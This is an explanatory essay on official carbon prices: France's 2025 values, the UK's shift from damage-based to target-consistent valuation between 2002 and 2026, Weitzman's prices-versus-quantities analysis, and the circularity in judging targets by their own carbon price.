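France has used official carbon values in public appraisal since the early 2000s. Its current figures come from France Stratégie's *La valeur de l'action pour le climat* (2025), the report of a commission chaired by Alain Quinet, who also led the 2008 and 2019 reviews. The value is €256 a tonne for 2025, in 2023 prices, and grows by 3.2% a year, the French discount rate for public projects. It reaches €300 in 2030, €563 in 2050 and €771 in 2060, and then stays flat.

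The value is a shadow price, so nobody pays it. In *Alain Quinet*, a May 2026 interview with the Toulouse School of Economics, Quinet noted that companies in the European carbon market pay less than €100 a tonne.

The commission used three models to estimate the cost of following the government's planned emissions year by year. It also tried a new approach with one of them, a detailed model of energy technologies called TiTAN. It added up the emissions in the plan, treated the total as a carbon budget, and used the model to determine when to make the cuts.

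| Year | Official value set in 2019 | TiTAN, yearly targets | TiTAN, carbon budget | Official value set in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | €187 | €115 | €263 | €256 |
| 2030 | €278 | €150 | €308 | €300 |
| 2040 | €555 | €510 | €422 | €411 |
| 2050 | €861 | €1,100 | €578 | €563 |

The two TiTAN runs use the same model and total emissions, but their prices differ by a factor of two in 2025 and again, in the other direction, in 2050. With a carbon budget, the model makes more of its cuts early and leaves about 5% of the way to net zero until after 2050, which is not possible under yearly targets. Yearly targets have practical advantages, though, because a government can check each year whether it is on course and can build up slowly while firms train workers and order equipment.

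The 2025 value rose from €187 to €256, officially because France now plans to halve its gross emissions between 1990 and 2030 instead of cutting them by 40%. The choice of method also affected the price. The value for 2050 fell by a third, although the target for that year was still net zero, because the commission relied mainly on the carbon budget run and applied the Hotelling rule from the start. This produced a path that begins higher and, as the French economic research institute OFCE (2025) notes, climbs more gradually.

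The other two models agreed much less, giving €232 and €65 for 2025. One produced no price for the years after 2045, and the other gave €11,909 for 2050, which the commission considered unrealistic. The last emissions to be eliminated, such as those from long-distance transport, have the least certain costs. Even TiTAN's figure for 2030 rises from €308 to €413 without the assumption that people will make changes such as heating their homes a little less and sharing cars more often. If French forests and soils absorb 20 million tonnes a year less than planned, no price can achieve the target, as with the limit of 50 in the four-option example.

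The commission therefore treated the models as evidence and settled the path by discussion, with an illustrative margin of €150 either way in 2050. It expects reviews to revise the values every five to ten years. The Haut-commissariat à la Stratégie et au Plan's *Avis du CS ESE sur la valeur de l'action pour le climat* (2025) welcomed the new values and called on officials to use them in all appraisals immediately.

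The price stays flat after 2060 because it only needs to grow at the discount rate while a country still has some of its carbon budget left to spread over time. Once the budget is used up, the price still cannot drop to zero, because fossil fuels will be cheap and people could go back to them. The commission let the price rise for ten years after the net zero date to protect investments that will not yet have paid for themselves.

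### Prices for the next few years only

In *A Near-Term to Net Zero Alternative to the Social Cost of Carbon*, Kaufman, Barron and colleagues (2020) proposed leaving out the distant years, which cause most of the difficulty. A government first picks a year for reaching net zero, then a path of emissions towards it. It uses a model to find the price that will keep the country on that path for about the next ten years, and repeats the exercise regularly.

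In the central estimates for the United States, which assume that emissions fall in a straight line, the 2025 price was $32 a tonne for net zero in 2060, $52 for 2050 and $93 for 2040. Prices for 2030 were about twice as high. Varying the assumptions for the 2050 target gave $34–64 in 2025 and $77–124 in 2030. Oil prices and other climate policies made the most difference. Models that look further ahead can disagree far more. *Net Zero Carbon Prices* (2020), a summary by Kaufman and colleagues, cites a range of $135 to $6,050 for 2030 among scenarios that limit warming to 1.5°C, so the agreement Evans and colleagues found for 2°C does not extend to stricter targets.

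The narrower range comes with two drawbacks. A price that doubles in five years grows by about 15% a year, so the straight-line path is unlikely to be the cheapest way to stay within a budget. An official appraising a railway also needs carbon values for decades ahead, which this method is designed not to supply.

Kaufman and colleagues also assume that other government policies, such as efficiency standards and support for new technologies, deliver some of the emissions cuts. This lowers the carbon price without necessarily lowering the total cost. If a separate rule forced the cement plant in the four-option example to make its 10 tonnes of cuts, the country would need only insulation and boilers for the rest of the 70 tonnes. The carbon price would fall from £90 to £50, but the total cost would rise by £1,100. Real policies like this may still be worthwhile, since Kaufman and colleagues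 include them to correct problems that a carbon price does not solve.

### When the two prices coincide

The target-consistent price equals the damage-based price when the target is itself optimal. An optimal target minimises the cost of cutting emissions plus the damage from the emissions that remain. At that point, cutting one more tonne costs exactly as much as the damage it prevents:

marginal abatement cost = marginal damage

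In the four-option example, a limit of 70 gives a target-consistent price of £90, however much damage each tonne does. If each tonne does £90 of damage, the limit is optimal and the damage-based price is also £90. If each tonne does £150 of damage, the limit is too loose, because the country leaves 5 tonnes of van cuts unmade that would each cost £90 and prevent £150 of harm. If each tonne does £30 of damage, the limit is too strict, because only the insulation is worth its cost.

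A damage estimate can be compared with a target-consistent price only if the estimate assumes that the country, or the world, meets the target. Baumol and Oates gave the example of a factory that does 50 cents of damage with each unit it produces, but would do only 20 cents' worth after installing the right smoke controls. The correct tax is 20 cents. Kaufman (2018), in *The Social Cost of Carbon in Taxes and Subsidies*, makes the same distinction for carbon. The US government's estimates used a projected path of emissions, while academic economists such as Nordhaus have calculated damage along the path that balances damage against the cost of cuts. Only the price on the balanced path has to match the cost of the last worthwhile cut. The two prices can be within $10 of each other in the near term, but the price on the balanced path may be much lower later.

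The prices would also have to match every year. EPA's damage-based price grows by about 1.6% a year between 2020 and 2050, while France's target-consistent value grows by 3.2%. Two such prices might be equal in one year and differ afterwards. They would stay equal only if the target were an optimal path of emissions, not just an optimal total.

Baumol and Oates thought that repeated revision could bring a standard close to the optimum. If the first cuts were cheaper than expected, the authorities could tighten the standard, and keep tightening it as long as the benefits of a further cut seemed to exceed its cost. But to judge that, the authorities would need at least a rough idea of the damage.

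## How the United Kingdom changed its method, 2002 to 2026

British officials have used both kinds of carbon price. Their first values, from January 2002, came from estimates of damage. According to the UK government's guide *Carbon valuation*, a working paper suggested £19 per tonne of carbon dioxide, within a range of £10 to £38. The value would rise by 27p a year, because later emissions would do more harm.

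### A damage price that assumed success

In 2006, the Stern Review, the government's study of the economics of climate change, found that the damage from a tonne of emissions depended on how much the rest of the world emitted. A tonne emitted in 2000 would do about £53 of damage if countries carried on as before, but £19 if they stabilised greenhouse gases at the equivalent of 550 parts per million of carbon dioxide. Officials therefore had to assume a path for global emissions before they could set a price.

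Price, Thornton and Nelson (2007), economists at the environment department, Defra, chose the lower figure in *The Social Cost Of Carbon And The Shadow Price Of Carbon*. They reasoned that Britain produced only 2% of the world's emissions and could not decide the path alone, and that the world was now much more likely to act on warming than to do nothing. A price that assumed inaction would therefore make Britain cut more than its efficient share. Adjusted for inflation and raised by 2% a year, this £19 figure for 2000 became £25.50 in 2007 and would reach £33 in 2020 and £60 in 2050.

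*Out of the Shadows* (Stanton and Ackerman, 2008), a report for the campaign group Friends of the Earth, noted that the 2002 value, adjusted in the same way, also came to about £25. The official price had not changed, even though the Stern Review had warned of much greater damage than most earlier studies. The main reason was the assumed path, but the exchange rate also mattered. Price and colleagues converted Stern's dollars at a long-run average rate, which made the price about 20% lower than Stern's own rate would have.

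The larger objection was that the price was based on emissions cuts it was supposed to help bring about. Assuming a safer emissions path reduces the estimated damage per tonne and so lowers the price, which lets more high-carbon projects through. A House of Commons committee, quoted by Stanton and Ackerman, called this a "fatal circularity". In *Peer Review*, Paul Ekins, then a professor at King's College London, gave the example of a third runway at Heathrow, which looked worthwhile at a carbon price based on a strong global agreement. If other countries approved similar projects on the same reasoning, the low emissions behind the price would be unachievable.

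Price and colleagues' answer was fair for a single project in a small country, provided that other governments were cutting emissions, but it fails once every government relies on it. A more practical worry was whether £33 a tonne in 2020 would be enough to meet Britain's own targets. The government's abatement curve suggested that it roughly would, but the consultancy McKinsey found that meeting even 90–95% of the 2020 target with cuts at home would need measures costing up to about £40–65 a tonne. Price and colleagues promised to look again within a year.

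### Why the government switched in 2009

By then the Climate Change Act 2008 had made the targets law. It required Britain to cut its emissions to 80% below their 1990 level by 2050 and to set carbon budgets along the way. In June 2009 the government set the first three budgets, which ran from 2008 to 2022. A month later the Department of Energy and Climate Change (DECC) replaced the damage-based price with a target-consistent one.

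DECC's *Carbon Valuation in UK Policy Appraisal* (2009) gave four main reasons for the change, including uncertainty about damage. Published estimates ran from zero to more than £1,000 per tonne of carbon (about £270 per tonne of carbon dioxide). The damage function in the model behind the Stern Review raised warming to a power drawn at random from between 1 and 3, and DECC accepted that the evidence for squaring warming instead of cubing it was not strong.

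DECC also worried that the harm from one more tonne of emissions is a poor guide if a small rise in temperature could set off a catastrophe at some unknown point. To limit this risk, the Committee on Climate Change, the government's statutory adviser, had recommended keeping the central estimate of warming in 2100 close to 2°C and the chance of reaching 4°C below 1%. It then worked out the emissions cuts this would take. The 80% target came from that work rather than from a comparison of costs and benefits.

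The third reason was that a damage-based price was not guaranteed to deliver the carbon budgets. Officials would reject measures the country needed if the price was below the cost of the last cut the budget required, and approve too many if it was above. Even a perfect estimate of damage would not have solved this, because governments had divided the global effort by negotiation. The cost of meeting a national target differs from country to country, while a tonne does the same damage wherever it is emitted.

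Finally, DECC wanted to discourage free-riding, in which a country benefits from other countries' cuts without making its own. Damage estimates vary so much that a reluctant government could justify a low one. This is the weakest of the four reasons, since the same government could just as easily adopt a loose target and derive a low price from that. The new method limits free-riding only where countries have already agreed on strict targets.

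The third reason is the most important, and it applies only after someone has set a limit. DECC accepted this and kept damage estimates as one source of evidence for choosing targets, but stopped using them to appraise individual policies.

### Two prices for the same gas

For 2020, DECC valued emissions from the traded sector at £25 a tonne (range £14–31). This sector consisted of power stations, heavy industry and other emitters inside the European Union's Emissions Trading System. DECC valued all other emissions, such as those from heating and road transport, at £60 a tonne (range £30–90). From 2030 a single value would apply, starting at £70 and rising in a straight line to £200 in 2050, with a range of 50% either way.

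The trading system capped total emissions from its members across Europe, and firms bought and sold allowances to emit. If a British power station burned less coal, it needed fewer allowances. A firm in another country could buy and use the spare ones, so total emissions stayed at the cap. Britain gained only the money it no longer had to spend on allowances, so DECC valued a tonne of emissions in this sector at the expected price of an allowance.

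Outside the trading system, a cut in British emissions did not let foreign firms emit more. Britain had promised to bring these emissions to 16% below their 2005 level by 2020, and each tonne cut helped it do so. The right carbon value was therefore the cost of the last tonne Britain had to cut to meet the target, read off an abatement curve.

If officials had used the average, £42.50, for both sectors, they would have approved a measure that cut power station emissions for £40 a tonne, although allowances cost only £25. They would also have rejected a home insulation scheme at £50 a tonne that was part of the cheapest plan for meeting the non-traded target, and the country would have fallen short of that target.

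Using two prices still conflicted with Baumol and Oates's proof that the cheapest plan requires the same marginal cost everywhere. Moving one tonne of cuts from home heating to power stations would have saved about £35, but European rules did not allow the swap. DECC described the two prices as the best response to an inefficient pair of targets and assumed that governments would remove the inefficiency by 2030.

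The new method lowered the near-term carbon value for roughly half of Britain's emissions. The traded value for 2020 was lower than the £33 that officials would have used under the old method.

### The peer reviews

DECC had sent a draft to outside experts, and seven of them commented. None opposed the move to abatement costs, but they disagreed about what should happen to damage estimates. In *Peer Review*, Dieter Helm, an economist at Oxford, argued that the government needs both prices, because the target-consistent price helps officials find the cheapest way to meet a target, while the damage-based price helps them judge whether the target is sensible. He added that a wide gap between the two would make the target less credible to the market.

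Ackerman (2009), in *Comments on "Carbon Valuation in UK Policy Appraisal"*, thought the problems with damage estimates were "insurmountable" and opposed using the estimates even to choose targets. Ackerman argued that governments should decide how much risk of catastrophe they can tolerate, set a limit accordingly, and find the cheapest way to stay within it.

Government economists mostly sided with Helm in the reply to reviewers that accompanied DECC's *Carbon Valuation in UK Policy Appraisal*. They wrote that nobody could tell whether a target was appropriate without some assessment of damage, and that an appeal to precaution does not supply a number. But they agreed to rely less on a single price per tonne when setting targets and more on evidence about particular impacts and risks.

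The government had the stronger argument in principle, but Ackerman's doubt matters in practice. Estimates that range from zero to £270 a tonne provide a very weak check. Every central value DECC published in 2009, from £25 to £200, falls within that range.

Helm's other main point was that the costs of cutting emissions are uncertain too. Companies that hope for subsidies or lighter rules have reason to misreport their costs to the government. Research can make a technology much cheaper, and the cost of a wind farm depends on the rest of the electricity system. The fall in the pound had recently made wind power far more expensive. Helm thought it remarkable that DECC had not compared earlier forecasts of abatement costs with the actual costs.

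Johnson (2009), in *Review of DECC draft*, estimated that the price needed to meet the target could almost double if officials had overestimated the emissions cuts available for under £90 a tonne by only about 10%. If cuts proved slightly easier than expected, the price could fall towards zero.

Ackerman singled out the price of oil. The cost of cutting emissions with an efficient car is the extra purchase price minus the money saved on fuel, so expensive oil makes the cut cheap or even profitable. In the year before the review, the price of oil had ranged from less than $40 to more than $120 a barrel.

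DECC's economists replied that uncertainty about abatement costs was far smaller than uncertainty about damage, and they published more tests of how the price changed under different assumptions. They did not respond to the request to compare past forecasts with results. They corrected Helm on one point, since part of the review criticized an energy model they had not used.

Ekins argued that officials can find out within a few years if a measure has cost more or cut emissions less than they expected, and then adjust the price. They cannot discover a mistake in a damage estimate for 2100 that soon. This is a better defence of using abatement costs than the size of the error.

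The reviewers also asked whether the new price measured what carbon prices usually measure. Economists normally value pollution at the damage it does, and Johnson was not sure that the cost of the most expensive cut needed to meet a target counted as an economic value. Johnson warned that if the damage-based price conflicted with the target, many economists would conclude that the target was incoherent. Johnson did not share that view but wanted DECC to answer it. In the final version, DECC acknowledges that the method departs from standard cost-benefit analysis and justifies this by the uncertainty and the thresholds.

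Watkiss (2009) argued in *Peer Review of the Proposed Revised Approach to Carbon Valuation* that the change solved one set of problems and created another. In the draft, the traded value jumped from £26 in 2020 to £70 in 2030. Watkiss took this as a sign that the cap up to 2020 was too loose for the country's long-term goal, and that Britain might build equipment in the meantime that would make later cuts extremely expensive. DECC's economists answered that if the cap was too loose, the government should tighten it rather than change the appraisal method. Their answer is consistent, but it means that a badly chosen target will produce a bad target-consistent price.

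The targets also leave out emissions from making the goods Britain imports. Helm pointed out that the country could therefore meet them while global emissions rose, if it imported more of what it used to make. The government economists treated this as a problem to address through international negotiations rather than the carbon price.

### The 2021 revision

DECC planned to review the non-traded and long-term values in 2011 and every five years after that. The government updated the traded values regularly but did not carry out its next full review until 2021. Parliament had replaced the 80% target with net zero in June 2019, so for more than two years officials appraised policies with values based on the old target.

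The UK government's *Valuation of greenhouse gas emissions* (2021) kept the target-consistent method but calculated the price differently. Officials gathered model scenarios from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations' climate science body, that limit warming to 1.5°C with little or no temporary overshoot. They took the median carbon price in 2040, which was £326 a tonne in 2020 prices. For other years, they assumed the price rises by 1.5% a year, so it is lower before 2040 and higher afterwards. They then set a range of 50% above and below each year's value.

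| Year of emission | Value set in 2007 | Values set in 2009 | Value set in 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | £33 | £25 traded, £60 non-traded | £241 |
| 2030 | £40 | £70 | £280 |
| 2050 | £60 | £200 | £378 |

Each column is in the prices of its own time, but inflation accounts for only a small part of the increases. The value for 2030 quadrupled between 2009 and 2021, mainly because the target changed.

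The 2021 values are target-consistent in a looser sense than in the four-option example. They are anchored to the cost of the last emissions cut in a world that meets the 1.5°C goal, rather than the last cut on a list of British options. Officials preferred a world figure from the IPCC because it came from outside the government and many researchers had reviewed the evidence. The government's own global model gave £576 for 2040, 77% higher than the IPCC figure.

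The growth rate was also a judgement, because the net zero target does not determine it. The same sets of scenarios gave a median of £163 for 2030, and the government's model gave £147, but working back from the 2040 value of £326 at 1.5% a year gives £280. Officials defended the higher figure by arguing that British targets require more early effort than global ones and that early investment makes later cuts cheaper. If they had followed the Hotelling rule with the Treasury's discount rate at the time, 3.5%, the same 2040 value would have produced about £195 for 2025 instead of £260.

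The revision also ended the split between traded and non-traded emissions in appraisal. Britain had left the European trading system and opened its own in January 2021. The government expected net zero to require further measures in the sectors the new system covers, so it told officials to value every tonne at the same rate. Where the price of a good already includes the cost of allowances, officials must adjust for this to avoid counting the carbon twice.

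The values have since risen with inflation. The central figures are £273 for 2025 and £398 for 2050, in 2022 prices, according to *Carbon valuation* (2025), a post from the Regulatory Policy Committee, which checks the government's impact assessments. In one of the post's examples, regulations on clean heating showed £153 million of benefits from carbon savings. In the other, regulations on help with energy bills included £70 million of carbon costs, which the government accepted in order to reduce fuel poverty. At the ends of the official range, the £153 million would be roughly £77 million or £230 million, a difference that could easily decide whether a policy appears worthwhile.

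### A lower price for allowances

The government still publishes traded values, but for a different purpose. They now show what allowances in the British scheme might cost under different scenarios, and officials use them to model the energy system. In February, the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero (DESNZ) published *Traded carbon values used for modelling purposes, 2025* (2026), which gives much lower near-term figures than DESNZ's *Traded carbon values used for modelling purposes, 2024* (2024).

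| Year | Published December 2024 | Published February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | £88 | £41 |
| 2030 | £78 | £50 |
| 2040 | £128 | £136 |
| 2050 | £124 | £235 |

These are the main "market" series, in 2024 and 2025 prices respectively, so the near-term falls are slightly larger than they look. DESNZ attributes the falls mainly to new data on emissions and abatement, including the closure of industrial sites, most importantly the blast furnaces at the Port Talbot steelworks. With fewer emitters competing for allowances, the cap became easier to meet. The values for the 2040s rose because the new model assumes a cleaner power grid, which leaves fewer cheap emissions cuts.

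The estimated price fell because the limit had become less tight, although each tonne emitted did as much damage as before. If Britain imports steel to replace what the furnaces made, some of the emissions may have moved abroad, as Helm had warned.

The appraisal values did not change. For a tonne emitted in 2030, an official designing a policy uses £280 in 2020 prices, while an allowance costs about £50 in the main DESNZ scenario, which is not a forecast. At that price, a firm in the trading scheme would not make many of the emissions cuts that the government considers worthwhile, unless regulations required them or subsidies made them profitable.

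### A new limit and a new discount rate

On 2 June 2026, the energy secretary asked Parliament to approve the Seventh Carbon Budget. Miliband (2026) told MPs that it limits emissions between 2038 and 2042 to the equivalent of 535 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, about 87% below the 1990 level. That averages 107 million tonnes a year. According to the debate published by Westminster Brief, the accompanying regulations add Britain's share of international aviation and shipping to the budgets from the sixth onwards.

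The Climate Change Committee had given its advice in February 2025. The government may set a budget above or below the committee's recommendation, but the Energy and Climate Intelligence Unit's *Analysis* notes that both Houses of Parliament must approve it. The sixth budget had gone through a small committee without a full debate in the Commons. The whole House voted on the seventh on 24 June, and TheyWorkForYou's *Draft Carbon Budget Order 2026* (2026) records that it passed by 329 to 93. Holder's *A decisive moment* (2026) reports that Labour, the Liberal Democrats and the Greens supported it, while the Conservatives and Reform opposed it.

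The day before, the House of Lords had voted by 61 to 60 to add a statement of regret to its approval. The UK Parliament's *Carbon Budget Order 2026* (2026) gives the text, in which the Lords predicted higher energy prices, lost industry and emissions moving to countries with dirtier power. The amendment did not block the budget, but votes like these matter more under a target-consistent method than under a damage-based one. If a later Parliament loosened the limit, officials would also have a reason to lower the carbon price, even if the science had not changed.

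In October the Treasury lowered the main rate at which appraisals discount the future, from 3.5% to 3%, after a review led by researchers at York (University of York, 2026). The Treasury published its response online on 28 October, according to EconoTimes' *HM Treasury Adds Green Book Discount Rate Review Response* (2026).

Under the pre-2009 method, a lower discount rate for damage would have raised the carbon price itself. The current values do not depend on the Treasury's discount rate, because officials chose the 1.5% growth rate separately. The Treasury's new, lower rate affects only the weight that an appraisal gives to each year. Discounted to 2026, the £398 for a tonne saved in 2050 is worth about £174 at the old rate and £196 at the new one, an increase of 12%.

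In 2021 the government promised to review its carbon values every five years, in step with the carbon budgets, so the next review was due in 2026. At the start of that year, the official guide still listed the 2021 review as the latest, and it is unclear whether the government has published a new one since. When officials anchored the price on 2040 in the 2021 review, Britain had no carbon budget for that year. The new review will be able to use the seventh carbon budget, which has 2040 as its middle year.

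## Whether a target or estimated damage should set the price

The British government's reasons for changing its method in 2009 fit a more general argument for basing the price on a target. Nobody can estimate the damage from a tonne of emissions well enough to base a price on it. Beyond some level of warming, harm may grow so fast that total emissions matter more than any single tonne. A legitimate body has already set a limit on the total, so officials should use the price that keeps emissions within it.

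The best-known defenders of this argument are Nicholas Stern, whose 2006 review shaped the old British price, and the Nobel laureate Joseph Stiglitz. They published *The Social Cost of Carbon, Risk, Distribution, Market Failures* (Stern and Stiglitz, 2021) the week the Biden administration was due to announce new carbon values. They warned that too low a figure could threaten American efforts to cut emissions, according to LSE's *Economists warn Against Biden administration underestimating the social cost of carbon*.

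### How much anyone can know about damage

*The Economics of Immense Risk, Urgent Action and Radical Change* (Stern, Stiglitz and Taylor, 2021), a revised version of the paper, bases its argument on the distinction between risk and uncertainty. A roulette player faces risk, because the possible results and their probabilities are known. Climate change involves uncertainty, because some of the outcomes are unknown, and so are the probabilities of many others. The planet was last 3°C warmer than in pre-industrial times about 3 million years ago, when seas were 10 to 20 metres higher, so there are no economic data for such conditions.

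Pezzey adds that more research may not help much. Geologists can test a theory about one part of the Earth on another part, but there is only one global climate. The climate also responds slowly, so damage observed in 2050 will be a poor guide to damage in 2150.

Official carbon values have been unstable. In 2021, the US government valued a tonne emitted in 2030 at $62. In *A Social Cost of Carbon Consistent with a Net-Zero Climate Goal*, Stern, Stiglitz and colleagues (2022) objected that this was too low to deliver net zero by 2050, and they regarded $100 as the minimum for 2030. EPA's 2023 value of $230 is well above that minimum, so their objection no longer applies, but the size of the increase supports their point about how sensitive the models are.

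Uncertainty only matters if it affects a decision, though. In the earlier example of a school choosing between two heating systems, the cleaner one was worth buying at any carbon price above £100 a tonne. An official who knew only that the damage was between £150 and £900 a tonne would know enough to choose the cleaner system.

The cost of meeting a target is uncertain too. Aldy, Kotchen and colleagues (2021) made this point in a *Science* article opposing any switch to target-consistent prices in the United States. Many models can only reach 1.5°C by assuming that power stations will burn plants for fuel and bury the carbon on a huge scale, which nobody yet does. This helps explain why estimates of the carbon price needed for that target vary so widely. Aldy and colleagues found that even for 2°C, target-consistent prices vary more than the US government's damage estimates.

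That last comparison is not quite fair, because the US estimates came from three models the government had selected. Across the wider literature, damage estimates range from $10 to more than $1,000, which is why some policymakers switched to targets, according to *Climate change economics* (2017). Ekins gives a better reason to prefer abatement costs, which is that officials can check them within a few years. Carbon market prices give some evidence of what emission cuts cost, as Pezzey notes, but no market reveals the damage from 4°C of warming.

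### When the total matters more than the price

Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) compares two ways of controlling pollution. A government can charge a fixed price per tonne and let firms decide how much to cut, or it can fix the amount of pollution and accept whatever the cuts cost. The two are equivalent if the government knows everything, but they differ because it has to choose before it knows what cuts will cost.

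Suppose a government thinks it best to cut 50 tonnes. It expects the last tonne to cost £100 and prevent £100 of damage, and each further tonne to cost £4 more than the one before. Each tonne then turns out to cost £20 more to cut than expected. Under a fixed limit, firms still cut 50 tonnes, and the last one costs £120. Under a £100 tax, they cut only 45, because the next tonne would cost more than the tax. The best amount is somewhere in between, and it depends on how quickly the damage prevented by each further tonne falls as cuts increase.

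| Fall in damage prevented per further tonne cut | Best cut | Loss under the limit | Loss under the tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| £1 | 46 tonnes | £40 | £2.50 |
| £16 | 49 tonnes | £10 | £160 |

The losses are measured against the best cut. If the damage per tonne is nearly constant, the tax does much better, because it lets firms avoid cuts that have become too expensive. If the damage per tonne changes quickly, leaving even a few tonnes uncut is costly, and the limit does better. Weitzman's general result, for curves that are roughly straight near the planned amount, is

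advantage of the price = σ² × (c − b) / 2c²

Here c is how steeply marginal cost rises (£4 in the example), b is how steeply marginal damage changes (£1 or £16), and σ² is the variance of the error in the cost estimate. The price is better than the limit if c is larger than b, and worse if c is smaller.

Uncertainty about the level of damage does not appear in the formula. Firms respond to their own costs, so a mistake about damage is equally harmful on average under a tax and a limit, except when costs and damage tend to be high at the same time. Uncertainty about damage therefore does not justify controlling the total unless there is also reason to think that marginal damage rises steeply.

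A threshold is a reason to set a quantity rather than a price. Weitzman's examples include the amount of pollution that makes a river just unfit for swimming, and a rescue operation that needs a certain number of flights. Offering airlines a price per flight for the rescue would be foolish, because too few planes might turn up.

But the location of the climate's thresholds is uncertain, unlike the number of flights a rescue needs. Suppose that crossing one would do £100 trillion of damage, and that it is equally likely to lie anywhere in the next 1,000 billion tonnes of emissions. Each tonne then adds a one-in-a-trillion chance of crossing it, or £100 of expected damage. That figure is the same throughout the range, so the expected damage curve is flat and a £100 price would work well. A threshold is a strong reason for a fixed limit only if people know roughly where it is.

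Stern, Stiglitz and Taylor would reject this calculation because it relies on probabilities they think nobody has. They recommend a "guardrail approach", in which governments ask what it would take to avoid the most extreme damage and whether the cost is acceptable. One argument for caution is that spending too much on emissions cuts is easier to reverse than warming. This is a good reason to set a stricter limit than the central estimates imply, but it does not determine how strict the limit should be.

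### Why economists disagree about carbon

Carbon dioxide does harm as a stock that builds up over many years. The world emits about 40 billion tonnes a year. At 0.45°C of warming per 1,000 billion tonnes, cutting one year's emissions by a tenth would reduce warming by about 0.002°C. The damage per tonne would hardly change, but making such a large cut within a year would be very expensive. Because marginal damage is nearly flat while marginal cost is steep, a price should do better than a limit. Newell and Pizer, in *Regulating Stock Externalities Under Uncertainty*, extended Weitzman's model to pollutants of this kind and found that, for greenhouse gases, a price brings several times the expected net benefit of a limit.

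The case for a price is weaker over several decades. If the price is too low for 25 years and the world emits an extra 10 billion tonnes a year as a result, warming increases by about 0.11°C. People also have time to replace power stations and vehicles over that period, so costs rise less steeply. Stern, Stiglitz and Taylor say that Nordhaus and economists who share his approach emphasise how sharply costs rise as the target approaches 2°C, while the governments that agreed on the target were more worried about how sharply the risks rise above it.

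Weitzman compared prices and quantities as ways to carry out a plan, and said that finding the right plan was a separate question. A target-consistent carbon value combines the two, because the government derives it from a total but officials apply it as a price. If cuts prove more expensive than expected, officials will approve too few and the country will miss its target, as it would with a tax. Near a real threshold, the government would need to revise the value quickly or enforce a cap as well.

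### Whether a target price measures a benefit

Aldy and colleagues object mainly that a target-consistent price is an estimate of cost. The social cost of carbon measures the benefit of cutting a tonne, so officials can compare it with what the cut costs. They can use a target-consistent price only to judge whether a cut is cheap compared with other ways of meeting the same target, not whether the target is worth meeting.

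In 2022, Stern, Stiglitz and colleagues answered this kind of objection partly by arguing that whoever chose the target must already have compared benefits and costs, at least implicitly. Governments knew what the economic models recommended when they signed the Paris Agreement, and judged the extra risk unacceptable and the cost of avoiding it acceptable. That is a reasonable defence of the target as a whole, but it does not show that the last and most expensive tonne is worth cutting, and the judgement may stop being valid if costs or evidence change.

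They also pointed to a long tradition, associated with the economists Ian Little and James Mirrlees, of basing shadow prices on what something costs to produce instead of what consumers would pay for it. Applied to carbon, this gives the best answer to the objection. If a country is certain to meet its limit exactly, saving a tonne at a new hospital leaves total emissions unchanged, as with British power stations under the European cap. The saving lets somebody else skip the most expensive cut, so its benefit is the cost of that cut, which is the target-consistent price.

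The answer depends on whether the country will keep to its target. If it is going to miss the target anyway, a tonne of emissions saved at the hospital lowers total emissions by a tonne, so the benefit is the damage that tonne would have done. A government that ignores its target has little basis for a target-consistent price.

As a compromise, Stern, Stiglitz and colleagues suggested adding a cap on greenhouse gas concentrations to the damage models, or at least comparing their results with target-consistent prices. Either would keep some estimate of damage in the calculation, and might satisfy American law. Aldy and colleagues had warned that a price based only on cost could fail in court, because US agencies often have to show that a rule's benefits justify its costs.

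### Who set the limit

Aldy and colleagues also objected that a target is a political choice, so the price can change with the government. The first Trump administration had no emissions target, which would have made its target-consistent price zero. Aldy and colleagues argued that damage estimates are closer to science, and that regular peer review would make the estimates harder for a future administration to undermine.

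Events since then have not supported this. The second Trump administration abandoned the government's damage estimates in 2025, while Britain's target-consistent values have survived several changes of prime minister. Legal protection seems to matter more than the method, however. Britain's target was in an act of Parliament, while President Biden's was only a pledge and would probably have been abandoned too.

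Politics can also affect a target-consistent price in less obvious ways. According to Aldy and colleagues, the British values for an 80% cut in emissions were based on the assumption that Britain would buy some of its cuts from abroad after 2030. This assumption made the price much lower, although nobody could be sure such purchases would be possible.

Their remaining objection is that governments set national targets with their own country in mind, which produces a different price in each. If every government used the same damage-based price, the world would make its cuts where they were cheapest. The objection is correct, but a common price would require governments to agree on an estimate of damage and to count harm to foreigners, which the United States left out of its estimates between 2017 and 2020.

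When Parliament has set a legitimate limit, a civil servant choosing between hospital designs can base the price on that limit alone, because they have no mandate to reopen Parliament's decision. But members of Parliament need to know about the damage when they decide what the limit should be.

### The circularity problem

If Parliament used the target-consistent price to judge its own target, the target would always pass, because the cheapest plan for meeting a limit includes no emissions cut that costs more per tonne than that price. Valuing every tonne at that price must therefore give benefits at least as large as the costs.

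The earlier four-option example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose each tonne does only £10 of damage, so none of the cuts is worth making.

| Limit | Cost of the plan | "Benefit" at the target-consistent price | Ratio | Damage avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 tonnes | £1,600 | £2,700 | 1.7 | £300 |
| 60 tonnes | £3,050 | £8,000 | 2.6 | £400 |

Both limits appear worthwhile, and the stricter one appears better even though it wastes more money. Tightening the limit requires a more expensive cut, which raises the value assigned to all the cheaper ones.

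### The Climate Change Committee's 2026 analysis

In March 2026, three months before Britain's Parliament voted on the Seventh Carbon Budget, the Climate Change Committee's *Supplementary analysis of the Seventh Carbon Budget* estimated that every £1 spent on reaching net zero would bring £2 to £4 of benefits. In the central case, the benefits between 2025 and 2050 were 3.3 times the costs, and the net benefit was £1,580 billion.

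The main analysis uses the government's target-consistent values. In 2023 prices, these are £281 for a tonne emitted in 2025 and £409 for one emitted in 2050. The Committee had used the same values to choose measures for its plan, and generally left out any that cost more per tonne. The circularity objection therefore applies to the headline figures.

The Committee describes the result as the value of avoided climate damage, although the price is an estimate of cost. It acknowledges that the carbon values do not include damage directly, but argues that they include it indirectly because climate science supports the targets behind them. It cites an IPCC finding that the global benefits of keeping warming below 2°C exceed the costs. But the carbon values come from scenarios for 1.5°C, which the finding does not quite cover.

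The net benefit in the Committee's figures depends almost entirely on the carbon price. Raising or lowering the carbon values by 50% changes the net benefit by £790 billion, so the carbon savings must be worth about £1,580 billion, which is the entire net benefit. The other costs and benefits, including investment, fuel savings and better health, roughly cancel out.

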